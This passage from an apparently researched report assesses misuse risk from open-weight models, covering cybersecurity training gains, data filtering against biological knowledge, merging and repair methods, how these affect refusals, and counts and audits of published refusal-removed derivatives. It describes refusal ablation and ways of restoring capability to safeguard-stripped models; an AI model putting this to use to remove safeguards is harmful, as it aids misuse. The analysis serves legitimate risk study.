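| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 1.45 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 1.09 |
| Toolathlon Verified (use of software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 1.22 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 1.09 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting security flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 2.23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 1.14 |

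GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 in coding, tool use and cybersecurity, and no score that Z.ai published for both models went down. Most of these scores are Z.ai's own measurements, and CAISI, a US government testing body, had found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 also scored 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on an index of nine evaluations run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

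According to the same article, Z.ai used reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, many of them built by AI agents, and designed the coding tasks to resemble long engineering jobs. In its launch post, quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai describes the tasks as "less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work". Such practice addresses the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as stopping too early and handling tools badly.

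Z.ai also deliberately trained its model for cybersecurity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company let the model practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments so that it would get better at finding flaws. Its score for finding flaws, measured by CyberGym, rose by 7.3 points, while its score for exploiting them more than doubled, a larger gain than the company had planned for. One explanation is that exploiting a flaw takes a longer chain of steps, so better general skill helps more. CyberGym scores also had much less room to improve.

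This fits the idea that general skill was the bottleneck but can't prove it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, more than six times as many as gpt-oss, and started from a much stronger model. Z.ai also added general and specialised practice at the same time and has not published a version trained with only one of them.

The table also doesn't rule out forgetting. Nearly all the published tests concern coding, tools or cybersecurity, and none measures the abilities that legal training damaged in other models, such as work in languages other than English. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the model's general knowledge scores less impressive than the rest. But it compares them with the scores of other companies' models, not with GLM-5.2's, so they don't show whether GLM-5.3 lost anything.

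Few misusers have the computing power and expertise to repeat this training, and Tse and colleagues see the risk at the frontier as concentrated among well-resourced actors. But misusers may not need to repeat it, because once the developer has published the weights, they can download a model that already has the general skill and only have to remove its refusals. Lowering a risk estimate because a parent model has poor agentic skill is therefore justified only for that parent, and the estimate may be out of date by the next release.

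### Knowledge a model never had

If a model didn't learn the dangerous knowledge in pre-training, removing its refusals makes it comply with requests but doesn't make its answers useful. Someone also has to train it on the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could use this as a safeguard. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for one model, and for the others they first removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats. They found suspect documents by searching for telltale terms, and in some versions a small language model then checked these documents and restored those it judged harmless. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computation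 used in training.

They measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, the same proxy questions that Dombrowski and colleagues used. They noticed that a model could get 46% of the original questions right just by picking the longest answer, so they kept only the questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

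Averaged over the two formats, the unfiltered model scored 39.7%, and the filtered models scored between 29.9% and 31.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so filtering removed roughly 60 to 67% of the score above chance. In the second format, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading was 56.1% without filtering and between 55.5% and 57.9% with it. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points. Most of the gain in the best average came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so the results don't show that filtering makes models better. They also don't measure what a model would lose if someone later trained it on the missing subject.

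### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The models remained resistant to relearning it, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject.

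The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not very much for a determined adversary, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get, and note that the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though these are only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous material.

Making a model comply can take only a small change to its weights, but teaching it a missing subject takes long training on narrow material, where forgetting is a serious possibility. This makes a capability discount more plausible when the model has to be taught the subject. A skilled adversary could limit the forgetting by mixing in general text, but this would take more computing and more work.

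Filtering leaves a large gap, however, because the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. A model with a search tool may therefore not need the knowledge in its weights, at least where the information is easy to find. A person could also look up that information without the model, which limits how much the model helps. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

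The models were also small and weak and had not been trained to follow instructions, and the tests were all multiple-choice. It is not yet known whether filtering works as well in a model the size of GLM-5.3.

### Why OpenAI's filtering seemed to do nothing

OpenAI had also limited the biology in gpt-oss's pre-training by filtering out hazardous biosecurity material and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training had not included that cut. After they gave both models the same training to reduce refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, so the cut had made no substantial difference.

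The two results conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a fact appears in 40 documents. Halving the data leaves about 20, which is probably still enough for a large model to learn the fact. A filter that catches 95% leaves two. OpenAI's comparison mostly tested the effect of halving, while the training data in *Deep Ignorance* was missing nearly everything that a deliberately over-cautious filter could catch. Gpt-oss is also far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn a fact from fewer examples.

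Casper and colleagues conclude that data filtering can keep models from gaining technical capabilities, but that the results may depend on how developers do it, and that model cards often give too little detail for a precise comparison. They also read the evidence as showing that removing a whole area of science gives more lasting protection than removing a niche topic. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how fine-tuning can bypass such safeguards in models built for biology.

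Filtering training data appears to do little against simple tendencies such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn these from almost any text because they require no precise knowledge, while a particular scientific fact comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. If they are right, a developer can keep some knowledge out of an open-weight model but has no comparable way to ensure that it keeps refusing harmful requests.

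## How merging and other repairs restore lost abilities

Anyone who damages an open-weight model by fine-tuning it can still download the original. This makes repair much easier, because the difference between the two sets of weights contains every change that fine-tuning made, useful or harmful. Merging works directly on this difference and needs no further training. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes merging a fine-tuned model with the original as a common way to recover general skills, though less systematically studied than other uses of merging. Its examples are language models that lost some of their ability to follow instructions after fine-tuning for animal sounds or robotics.

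### Task vectors and interpolation

Take the law firm's contract model again. Fine-tuning raised its score on contracts from 50% to 65% and lowered its score on general knowledge from 80% to 72%. Subtracting each of the parent's weights from the matching weight in the derivative gives the task vector, t. The simplest merge, interpolation, adds only part of the task vector to the parent:

merged weights = parent + λt

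If λ is 0, the result is the parent, and if λ is 1, it is the derivative. At 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models.

Half the change might be expected to bring half the gain and half the damage. It can do better than that, because near the bottom of a valley the loss grows with the square of the distance. The parent lies near the bottom for its old tasks, so moving λ times as far from it causes only λ² times the damage. The derivative lies near the bottom for the new task. The merged model is (1 − λ) times as far from that point as the parent is, so it keeps only (1 − λ)² of the parent's extra error on the new task. At λ = 0.5, the merged model has 25% of the damage and 75% of the gain. If test scores change in proportion to the losses, the firm can choose among these models:

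| λ | Damage remaining | Gain kept | General knowledge score | Contract score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 0% | 0% | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 51% | 79.3 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 78.0 | 61.3 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 91% | 76.1 | 63.7 |
| 1 (derivative) | 100% | 100% | 72.0 | 65.0 |

At the halfway point, retained capability on general knowledge rises from 0.90 to 0.975, and the firm's model loses less than 4 points on contracts.

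### How real models compare with the formula

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between the pre-trained versions of several open-weight models and the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Here the pre-trained version plays the part of the parent. For Google's Gemma-3 with 12 billion weights, the scores in per cent were:

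| Test | Pre-trained | Halfway | Instruction-tuned | Gain kept halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.4 | 47.5 | 77.1 | 49% |
| MATH, hardest level | 16.3 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 68% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 54.3 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4 | 44.1 | 39.8 | none to keep |

The formula's 75% falls within the range of measured shares, but it would have misled anyone who cared mainly about following instructions. On MMLU-Pro, instruction tuning had lowered the score, and the halfway model scored higher than either version. The formula can't produce that result because it assumes the parent is already at the best point for its old tasks. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier say they have no formal theory of why this happens. The best merges beat the instruction-tuned version on MMLU-Pro by more than 4 points for the models with 12 billion and 27 billion weights,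 but only marginally for smaller ones.

The squared terms in the formula approximate the loss well only near its minimum. Values of λ above 1 exaggerate the fine-tuning, and raising λ from 1.1 to 2 cut the model's IFEval score from 75.4% to 10.3% and its score on the hardest mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%. Even between 0 and 1, the straight line from parent to derivative may cross a region of high loss, where a merged model is worse than both. Fine-tuned models usually have no such region between them and their starting point, a property called linear mode connectivity.

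Merging is more likely to cause problems when the two models' weights are far apart. Harmon and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Coder with its parent. Compared with the unmerged coding model, the merged model lost a moderate number of correct answers and gained few. A similar test with OpenThinker, a reasoning model, produced small overall gains along with moderate losses. They conclude that merging did not reduce forgetting in their setting, and suspect that the weights had moved further apart than in most merging research.

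Models with different ancestors are even harder to merge. Two networks trained separately may use different units for the same skill, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) describes early attempts to solve this by reordering one network's units to match the other's. Merging a derivative with its parent doesn't require this reordering.

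### Other ways to merge

Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same parent, which can improve accuracy and robustness. Task arithmetic treats each fine-tuned skill as a vector that users can add to the parent or subtract from it. Adding two skills gives parent + λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the skill vectors and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strengths.

Two task vectors may push the same weight in opposite directions, so some methods edit the vectors before combining them. TIES discards the smallest changes, chooses either an increase or a decrease for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. LiNeS scales the changes differently from layer to layer. *ORBIT* (2026) lists several techniques that merge repeatedly during training.

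Merged models can lose an ability even when their vectors do not conflict. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3, with 1 billion weights, to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests. The first graded 77.0% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88.0% of requests designed to trick it. The researchers then merged the two models in four ways, giving each equal weight. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the trick requests, but none graded more than 12.9% of medical requests correctly, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

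The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer, partly because it came from about 29 times as many examples. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on the same number of examples as the grader and merged again. Three of the merging methods still produced models that graded at most 10.5% correctly. The fourth produced one that reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%.

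Length therefore explains only part of the failure. The original Gemma graded 0.3% of requests correctly, so it probably wasn't answering in the required form, and half of the grading vector may have been too little to change that. An ability that needs some minimum amount of the vector will not shrink smoothly as λ falls. The experiment covered one small model and one pair of skills, and the researchers did not test general knowledge or reasoning.

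### *Spectral Unforgetting*

Interpolation shrinks every change by the same proportion. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tried to remove only the changes that do the damage. They fully fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of seven harmless tasks, including medical exam questions and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. They then tested the 14 derivatives on nine benchmarks outside those tasks.

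That gave 126 scores to compare with the parents' scores. Counting only changes of at least 3 points, 30 fell and 55 rose. Thirteen of the 14 derivatives did worse on at least one benchmark, and the losses were concentrated in a few places. In the largest drop, Qwen trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but it improved on several other benchmarks.

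The repair rests on an assumption about what fine-tuning does to a weight matrix. Abro and Tahir suppose that the new skill sits in a few strong patterns, and that the rest of the change is residue from the randomness of training, which nothing in the training process removes. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes the change Δ as a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

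Each number s is the strength of one pattern. Random matrix theory predicts how strong a pattern can be by chance, which gives a cut-off. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 9, 4, 1.1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median would be 1, and only the first two patterns would exceed the cut-off. The method adds the patterns above the cut-off to the parent's weights and discards the rest. In one of Llama's matrices, 30 of the 3,072 patterns were above it.

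Abro and Tahir compared this with interpolation at λ = 0.5, with a pruning method called FAPM that reverts 90% of the changes, and with derivatives trained by LoRA from the start. In the table, "damage repaired" is the average share of each loss that the method won back, and "extra gains kept" is the average share of each unplanned improvement that survived. All figures are in per cent:

| Method | Damage repaired | Extra gains kept | Target-task score kept |
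|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral repair | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Halfway interpolation | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| FAPM pruning | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |

Halfway interpolation repaired almost exactly 75% of the damage, as the simple formula predicts. It also kept about 82% of the total gain on the target tasks across the seven Llama models. Spectral repair's main advantage was preserving more of the unplanned improvements. The two methods repaired similar amounts of damage, though interpolation did better on the four largest losses. The medical Qwen model's GSM8K score recovered to 81.6% with spectral repair and 85.9% with interpolation, and its medical score stayed at about 75% with either method.

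The better method also depended on the model. On a balance of general and target scores, spectral repair did better than interpolation for six of the seven Qwen derivatives and tied on the other. For the Llama derivatives, interpolation did better on four and spectral repair on one, with two ties. TIES and DARE repaired very little at their usual settings, because they are designed to combine several models and barely shrink the weight changes from fine-tuning when given only one.

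A repair can also cause damage. After training on logic questions, Qwen scored within 3 points of its parent's 47.7% on a trivia test, but spectral repair lowered its score to 28.9%. Of all the scores that fine-tuning had left roughly unchanged, about 15% were at least 3 points below the parent's after spectral repair, and about 10% were after interpolation. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method deletes any useful change spread thinly over many weak patterns. They trained each derivative only once, and neither model had more than about 4 billion weights, so the ranking of methods could differ for larger models.

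### Repairs that leave the fine-tuned weights in place

Interpolation and spectral repair both put back some of the parent model's weights, so a recovered score doesn't show whether the knowledge survived in the fine-tuned model or came from the parent. A repair that keeps the fine-tuned model's weights fixed gives a better indication of whether the knowledge survived.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network to each derivative, increasing its number of weights by about 0.13%. The side network corrects the model's internal activity just before it produces a word. A gate adjusts the strength of the correction according to the prompt, so that it does not disturb the model's work on its specialist subject. A second network, trained on nine derivatives of the same parent, generates the side network for a new derivative without using any data from that derivative's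 field.

The researchers tested this on LoRA derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from three fields left out of that training. Before repair, the derivatives averaged about 82% of their parents' score on 15 general benchmarks. After repair, they averaged 93.4% and kept 99.5% of their specialised score. When the researchers left the correction on for every prompt, the general score rose further but the specialised score fell.

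A Qwen derivative trained to sort short voice commands shows how reversible a loss can be. Its parent scored 39.3% on a mathematics test and 56.1% on HumanEval, the programming test. The derivative scored 0.0% and 1.8%, and adding the side network raised its scores to 35.8% and 36.0%. The side network has so few weights that it could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so most of that ability must have remained in the derivative. But Tang and colleagues trained their side networks on labelled general examples, and the repaired models beat their parents on several multiple-choice tests, so part of the average recovery probably comes from the new training rather than from restored ability.

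*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examines Goedel Prover, a model specialised in writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The model had stopped using software tools, and merging could not both restore tool use and preserve its proof-writing. Training it on examples of tool use in proof-writing did restore its general tool use, which suggests that the skill had been dormant.

### Replay and distillation

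Replay with ordinary web text greatly reduced forgetting in Riemer and colleagues' experiment but barely helped the Brazilian clinical models. Abro and Tahir object that replay requires a representative sample of the original pre-training text, which developers rarely release. Tang and colleagues mention a workaround in which the model writes its own training examples.

Distillation from the parent uses the parent's answers in place of old data. The trainer gives both models the same general prompts and adjusts the derivative until its output probabilities resemble the parent's. In the usual form, training minimises

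loss on the new task + β × KL(π₀‖π)

where π₀ is the parent, π is the derivative, and β sets how strongly the parent holds the derivative back. Someone who wants to repair a finished derivative can drop the first term or keep some specialised examples so that the new skill survives. Riemer and colleagues' penalty on divergence from the parent, which did well at a low strength alongside replay, worked in a similar way.

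The methods differ more in cost than in the access they require:

| Repair | What it requires | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Parent and derivative | No training, and an ordinary processor is enough |
| Spectral repair | Parent and derivative | At most 3 minutes on one specialised chip for the models tested |
| Generated side network | Parent, derivative, general prompts and a generator trained on related derivatives | Little for each new model, but the generator needs training first |
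| Replay | General text and a training run | Roughly double, with one old example for each new one of similar length |
| Distillation | Parent, general prompts and a training run | About a third more per example than ordinary training |

The last figure follows from a rule of thumb that a training step takes about three times as much compute as running the model once. In distillation, the parent model also has to process each example.

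With an open-weight model, an outsider can meet all of these requirements. The parent is public, and anyone who runs it can read its output probabilities, which companies that host closed models often withhold. Replay and distillation let the trainer choose which abilities to train, but they require a working training set-up and some skill, and a badly run repair can cause more forgetting. Interpolation takes almost no skill, so even a hobbyist can try several values of λ and keep the best result. The recovery figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show which method restores the most ability.

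### What happens to refusals

A repair that pulls a derivative back towards its parent can restore the parent's refusals along with its general knowledge. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues used merging to restore refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless conversations between patients and doctors. The parent complied with 1.2% of 330 harmful requests, and the derivative with 38.9%. Interpolating between the two models cut the rate to 4.1% without lowering the quality of the medical answers.

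Interpolation had a weaker effect on models trained on reasoning, code or software tools, removing 45% to 71% of the rise in harmful compliance. Training had raised compliance much less in these models, to between 3.5% and 14.8%. The choice of method also mattered. DARE and a form of interpolation along a curve left the medical model's compliance at 23% to 24%. Farn and colleagues found the best balance at a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6, in models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights.

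Spectral repair had a similar effect, although Abro and Tahir designed it without any safety data. They tested six of their derivatives on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had lowered the refusal rate in four of them, and the repair reversed 59% to 100% of each drop. For example, one Llama model refused 88.0% of the requests before it was fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, 75.5% afterward, and 84.0% after repair. The repair also reduced excessive caution in a Qwen derivative, which had refused 15.6% of harmless requests, compared with 2.8% for its parent. After repair, it refused 4.0%.

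Merging a derivative with a model that never had safety training can instead make its behaviour less safe. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier measured toxic language in their merges with a test on which a higher score is safer. The instruction-tuned Gemma scored 86.4 and the pre-trained version 43.2. At λ = 0.9, with only a tenth of the change undone, the score dropped to 58.2, while the IFEval score fell by less than a point. Safe behaviour did not follow the smooth curve, though such an abrupt drop may partly reflect how the test scores answers. The merges changed the model's knowledge much less than its behaviour, with accuracy on WMDP, the proxy for hazardous knowledge, staying between 56% and 59% throughout.

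*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024), which Choudhary and colleagues cite, found that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. In Choudhary and colleagues' own experiment, the merged model kept its refusal behaviour but lost a finer skill. Which behaviour survives seems to depend on the models and how strongly each was trained, and there is no general rule that merging makes a model safer or less safe.

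If someone has removed a model's refusals on purpose, repairing it by interpolation may restore general ability but also bring back some of the refusals. Farn and colleagues' results can't show how many would return, because their models had become compliant by accident. Deliberate training makes a more concentrated change, which a merge might dilute less. Replay and distillation mainly affect whatever the chosen training material covers, so they won't necessarily affect refusals in the same way.

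TamperBench and the studies of refusal ablation found that good refusal removal lowers most models' scores on general tests by only a few points, so there is often little to repair. Repair matters more for derivatives trained heavily in a narrow field or trained carelessly. The harmless cases suggest that much of their loss can be reversed at low cost, so a low score at release may not last.

### How little of the evidence concerns misuse

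The experiments described above all restored general ability in models with a harmless speciality or ordinary instruction tuning. None of them started with a model whose refusals had been removed, merged it to improve its abilities, and then measured both its capability and its compliance. People do make such merges. 10a Labs counted 547 among the repositories it linked to the removal of safeguards, but it does not report whether the merged models reason better.

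The results for harmless models probably carry over in part to harmful ones, since the arithmetic is the same whatever the speciality. They are least reliable for judging whether one model can regain its general ability, keep its specialised skill and still comply, which is the question that matters most for misuse. However, a user may not need one model that does all three, because a weak but compliant model can work alongside a stronger one without any repair to its weights.

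## What published derivatives are like

Most of the research teams described so far tested their models before reporting on them, and some kept only the best of many attempts. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face don't have to test it. Several groups have counted the downloadable models that have had refusals removed, but few have measured how capable they are.

### The 10a Labs census

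10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 43 search terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 more ambiguous ones, including terms in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages to which people upload models or data. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them:

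| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original refusal-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Most compressed copies come from people who did not make the original. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one, but three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. Since the copies are in other accounts and on other sites, a model usually stays available after its maker or Hugging Face deletes the original.

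Models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card, make up 41% of all entries.

Output rose sharply in November 2025, after a new tool automated refusal ablation, which had previously required some knowledge of a model's internals. Makers published about 89 originals a month over the preceding 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models. Roughly 155 a month were made by other or unknown methods, which is still well above the earlier rate. Some of these may also have come from the tool, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made.

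Automation could have made the average derivative worse by letting people publish models they can't evaluate, or better by replacing clumsy manual edits. The census doesn't show whether quality rose or fell, because 10a Labs counted models but did not test them.

The researchers also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to a model whose refusals have been removed. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. GPT-5 classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

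New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed. 10a Labs link this growth to the spread of a service that makes models easy to install on a personal computer. Developers therefore seem to have responded more to convenience than to the number of models available.

### What the counts leave out

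A repository may have thousands of users or none, and two repositories may hold the same weights. GPT-5 classified each entry only once, and 10a Labs did not have people check a sample, so GPT-5's error rate is unknown. This matters most for judgements that are open to interpretation, such as whether an application is malicious. The search missed private collections and other hosting sites, and GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per query probably hid some applications.

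Totals also depend on the definition. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped the links between 17,104 models on Hugging Face and between those models and training datasets. Starting from a small set of known cases, they used these links to identify 11,598 models as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4%. But their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including those that never had refusal training. The most downloaded model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is an ordinary pre-trained model from Mistral AI. Nobody had removed refusals from it, so it can't have lost any ability that way.

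*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, gives a more recent figure. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags that indicate removed safeguards. Makers choose these tags themselves, and the figure may include compressed copies, so it is not directly comparable with the 3,471 originals in the census.

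### An audit of twelve variants

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, from August 2026, is the work of one community tester with a single graphics card. It compares twelve published derivatives of Gemma 4 12B, a Google reasoning model with 12 billion weights, against their parent. Makers had produced ten of them by refusal ablation and two with LoRA. The tester chose them for their popularity and recency, so they are not a random sample. The results, in per cent, were:

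| Test | Parent | Lowest variant | Highest variant | Lowest retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0 | 27.6 | 50.1 | 0.55 |
| GPQA | 38.9 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 0.79 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 72.9 | 50.7 | 73.0 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62.2 | 45.0 | 60.6 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 88.5 | 77.2 | 89.8 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 82.0 | 53.1 | 83.4 | 0.65 |
| HellaSwag | 58.6 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 0.98 |

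Most of the variants did much better than the worst ones. On MMLU-Pro, seven of the twelve lost 2 points or less, three lost about 5 or 6, and the other two lost 10.8 and 22.4. The median loss was 1.9 points, a retained capability of 0.96. TruthfulQA is the only test in the table on which every variant scored below the parent.

Variants that lost more capability were not more compliant. The two with the largest MMLU-Pro losses complied with 61% and 67% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while four others complied with between 72% and 86% and lost no more than 2 points on MMLU-Pro. Someone who picks a variant at random may therefore get a poor one, but can avoid this by comparing published test results first.

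Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* applies similar tests to 23 derivatives of a smaller Gemma model, which has about 4.5 billion weights, or 8 billion including the tables that turn words into numbers. Four of the 23 were not attempts at refusal ablation. On MMLU-Pro, 14 of the derivatives scored within a point of the parent's 44.0%, and five lost more than 10 points. Two were bit-for-bit identical uploads from different accounts, and another two were almost identical. The identical pair's scores differed by a point on GPQA, which gives a rough measure of noise, so gaps of that size between other variants mean little.

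The method has other limitations. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, which lowered scores by about 25 points compared with Google's own figures, and the losses might differ in normal use. Another language model judged compliance. However, the tester published the full tables and a list of mistakes made along the way, which makes the work easier to check than most claims about published derivatives.

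### How published variants fail

On GSM8K, the worst of the twelve variants lost points mainly because it kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of space, which happened on 38.2% of the problems, compared with 7.6% for the parent. When it did give an answer, it was right 86.0% of the time, close to the parent's 88.7%. Abliterlitics treats the 86.0% as the model's true capability. That may be too high, because a model is more likely to get stuck on hard problems, and excluding them leaves an easier set. The score across all problems, 53.1%, better describes what a user gets from a single attempt, though a user who tries again might do better.

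The same variant also lost 22 points on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The tester scored these by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so unfinished reasoning can't explain the loss. The edit must have damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to use it.

Formatting makes some losses look more serious than they are. One derivative of the smaller Gemma scored 60.4% on GSM8K when a marker was required before the answer, but 81.0% when any final number counted. Its parent scored 87.0% and 88.0% under the same two rules, so about three-quarters of the derivative's apparent loss was due to formatting.

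Some uploads are faulty. Six of the twelve variants had broken configuration files, which the tester had to repair before the models would load. The two LoRA derivatives had a less obvious fault. Their makers had added the LoRA changes to the parent's weights and saved the result in a 16-bit format, but the changes were about ten times too small for that format to record. Rounding erased most of them, which left the combined files very close to the original Gemma. Abliterlitics avoided this problem by testing the LoRA changes separately from the parent's weights.

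### Small parents

A published derivative can be weak because its parent was weak, even if its maker did no damage. Of the two Gemma parents, the one with 12 billion weights scored 6 points higher than the smaller one on MMLU-Pro (50.0% against 44.0%) and 10 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard (72.9% against 62.9%). The MMLU-Pro difference is about three times the median loss among the twelve variants. However, the larger model scored lower on GSM8K, partly because it sometimes failed to finish its reasoning.

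Across a wider range of sizes the gap can be much larger, as Dombrowski and colleagues' biology scores for the Llama family showed.

Retained capability does not reflect this weakness, because it compares a derivative only with its own parent. An undamaged copy of the smaller Gemma has a retained capability of 1.00 and scores 44.0% on MMLU-Pro. One of the twelve larger variants has a retained capability of 0.89 and scores 44.4%. The two perform about equally well on this test, although only the second is weaker than its parent.

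The large share of small models in the census is weak evidence that the threat from published derivatives is limited, because the census ended in March 2026 and counted each repository once, whatever its size. Since then, makers have published refusal-removed versions of much larger models. Stokel-Walker describes derivatives of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and a recent DeepSeek model, some of which their makers advertised for cyberattacks. On 28 October 2026, two refusal-removed language models were among the trending entries on *Models*, Hugging Face's main listing. One had 27 billion weights and 1.73 million downloads, and the other had 748 billion weights and 27,100 downloads. Few people can run a model with 748 billion weights at home, but a criminal service could rent the hardware and sell access.

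### Compression to fewer bits

Compression of this kind, called quantisation, stores each weight with fewer binary digits, or bits. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. A typical method divides the weights into small blocks and rounds every weight in a block to one of a few evenly spaced values. With b bits there are 2ᵇ possible values, so if the weights in a block run from −a to a,

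step between values ≈ 2a / (2ᵇ − 1)

Suppose a is 0.15. The step is then about 0.001 at 8 bits, 0.02 at 4 bits, and 0.043 at 3 bits. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. The average squared error is about the step squared divided by 12, so removing one bit roughly quadruples it. Smaller blocks reduce the error, because an unusually large weight then increases the step for fewer other weights.

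Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 13 compressed formats. The average covers GSM8K, HellaSwag, IFEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA:

| Version | File size, % of original | Average score | GSM8K score | Retained capability on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 100 | 69.5 | 77.6 | – |
| 8-bit | 53 | 69.4 | 77.5 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit, one of the better formats | 29 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 1.00 |
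| 3-bit, mildest | 27 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 0.95 |
| 3-bit, harshest | 23 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 0.88 |

At 4 bits, the file shrinks by about 70% with almost no loss on these tests. Going down to 3 bits saves little more space and can lower scores by several points. The loss depends on the format as well as the number of bits. Some 5-bit versions scored slightly higher than the original, which Kurt attributes to chance.

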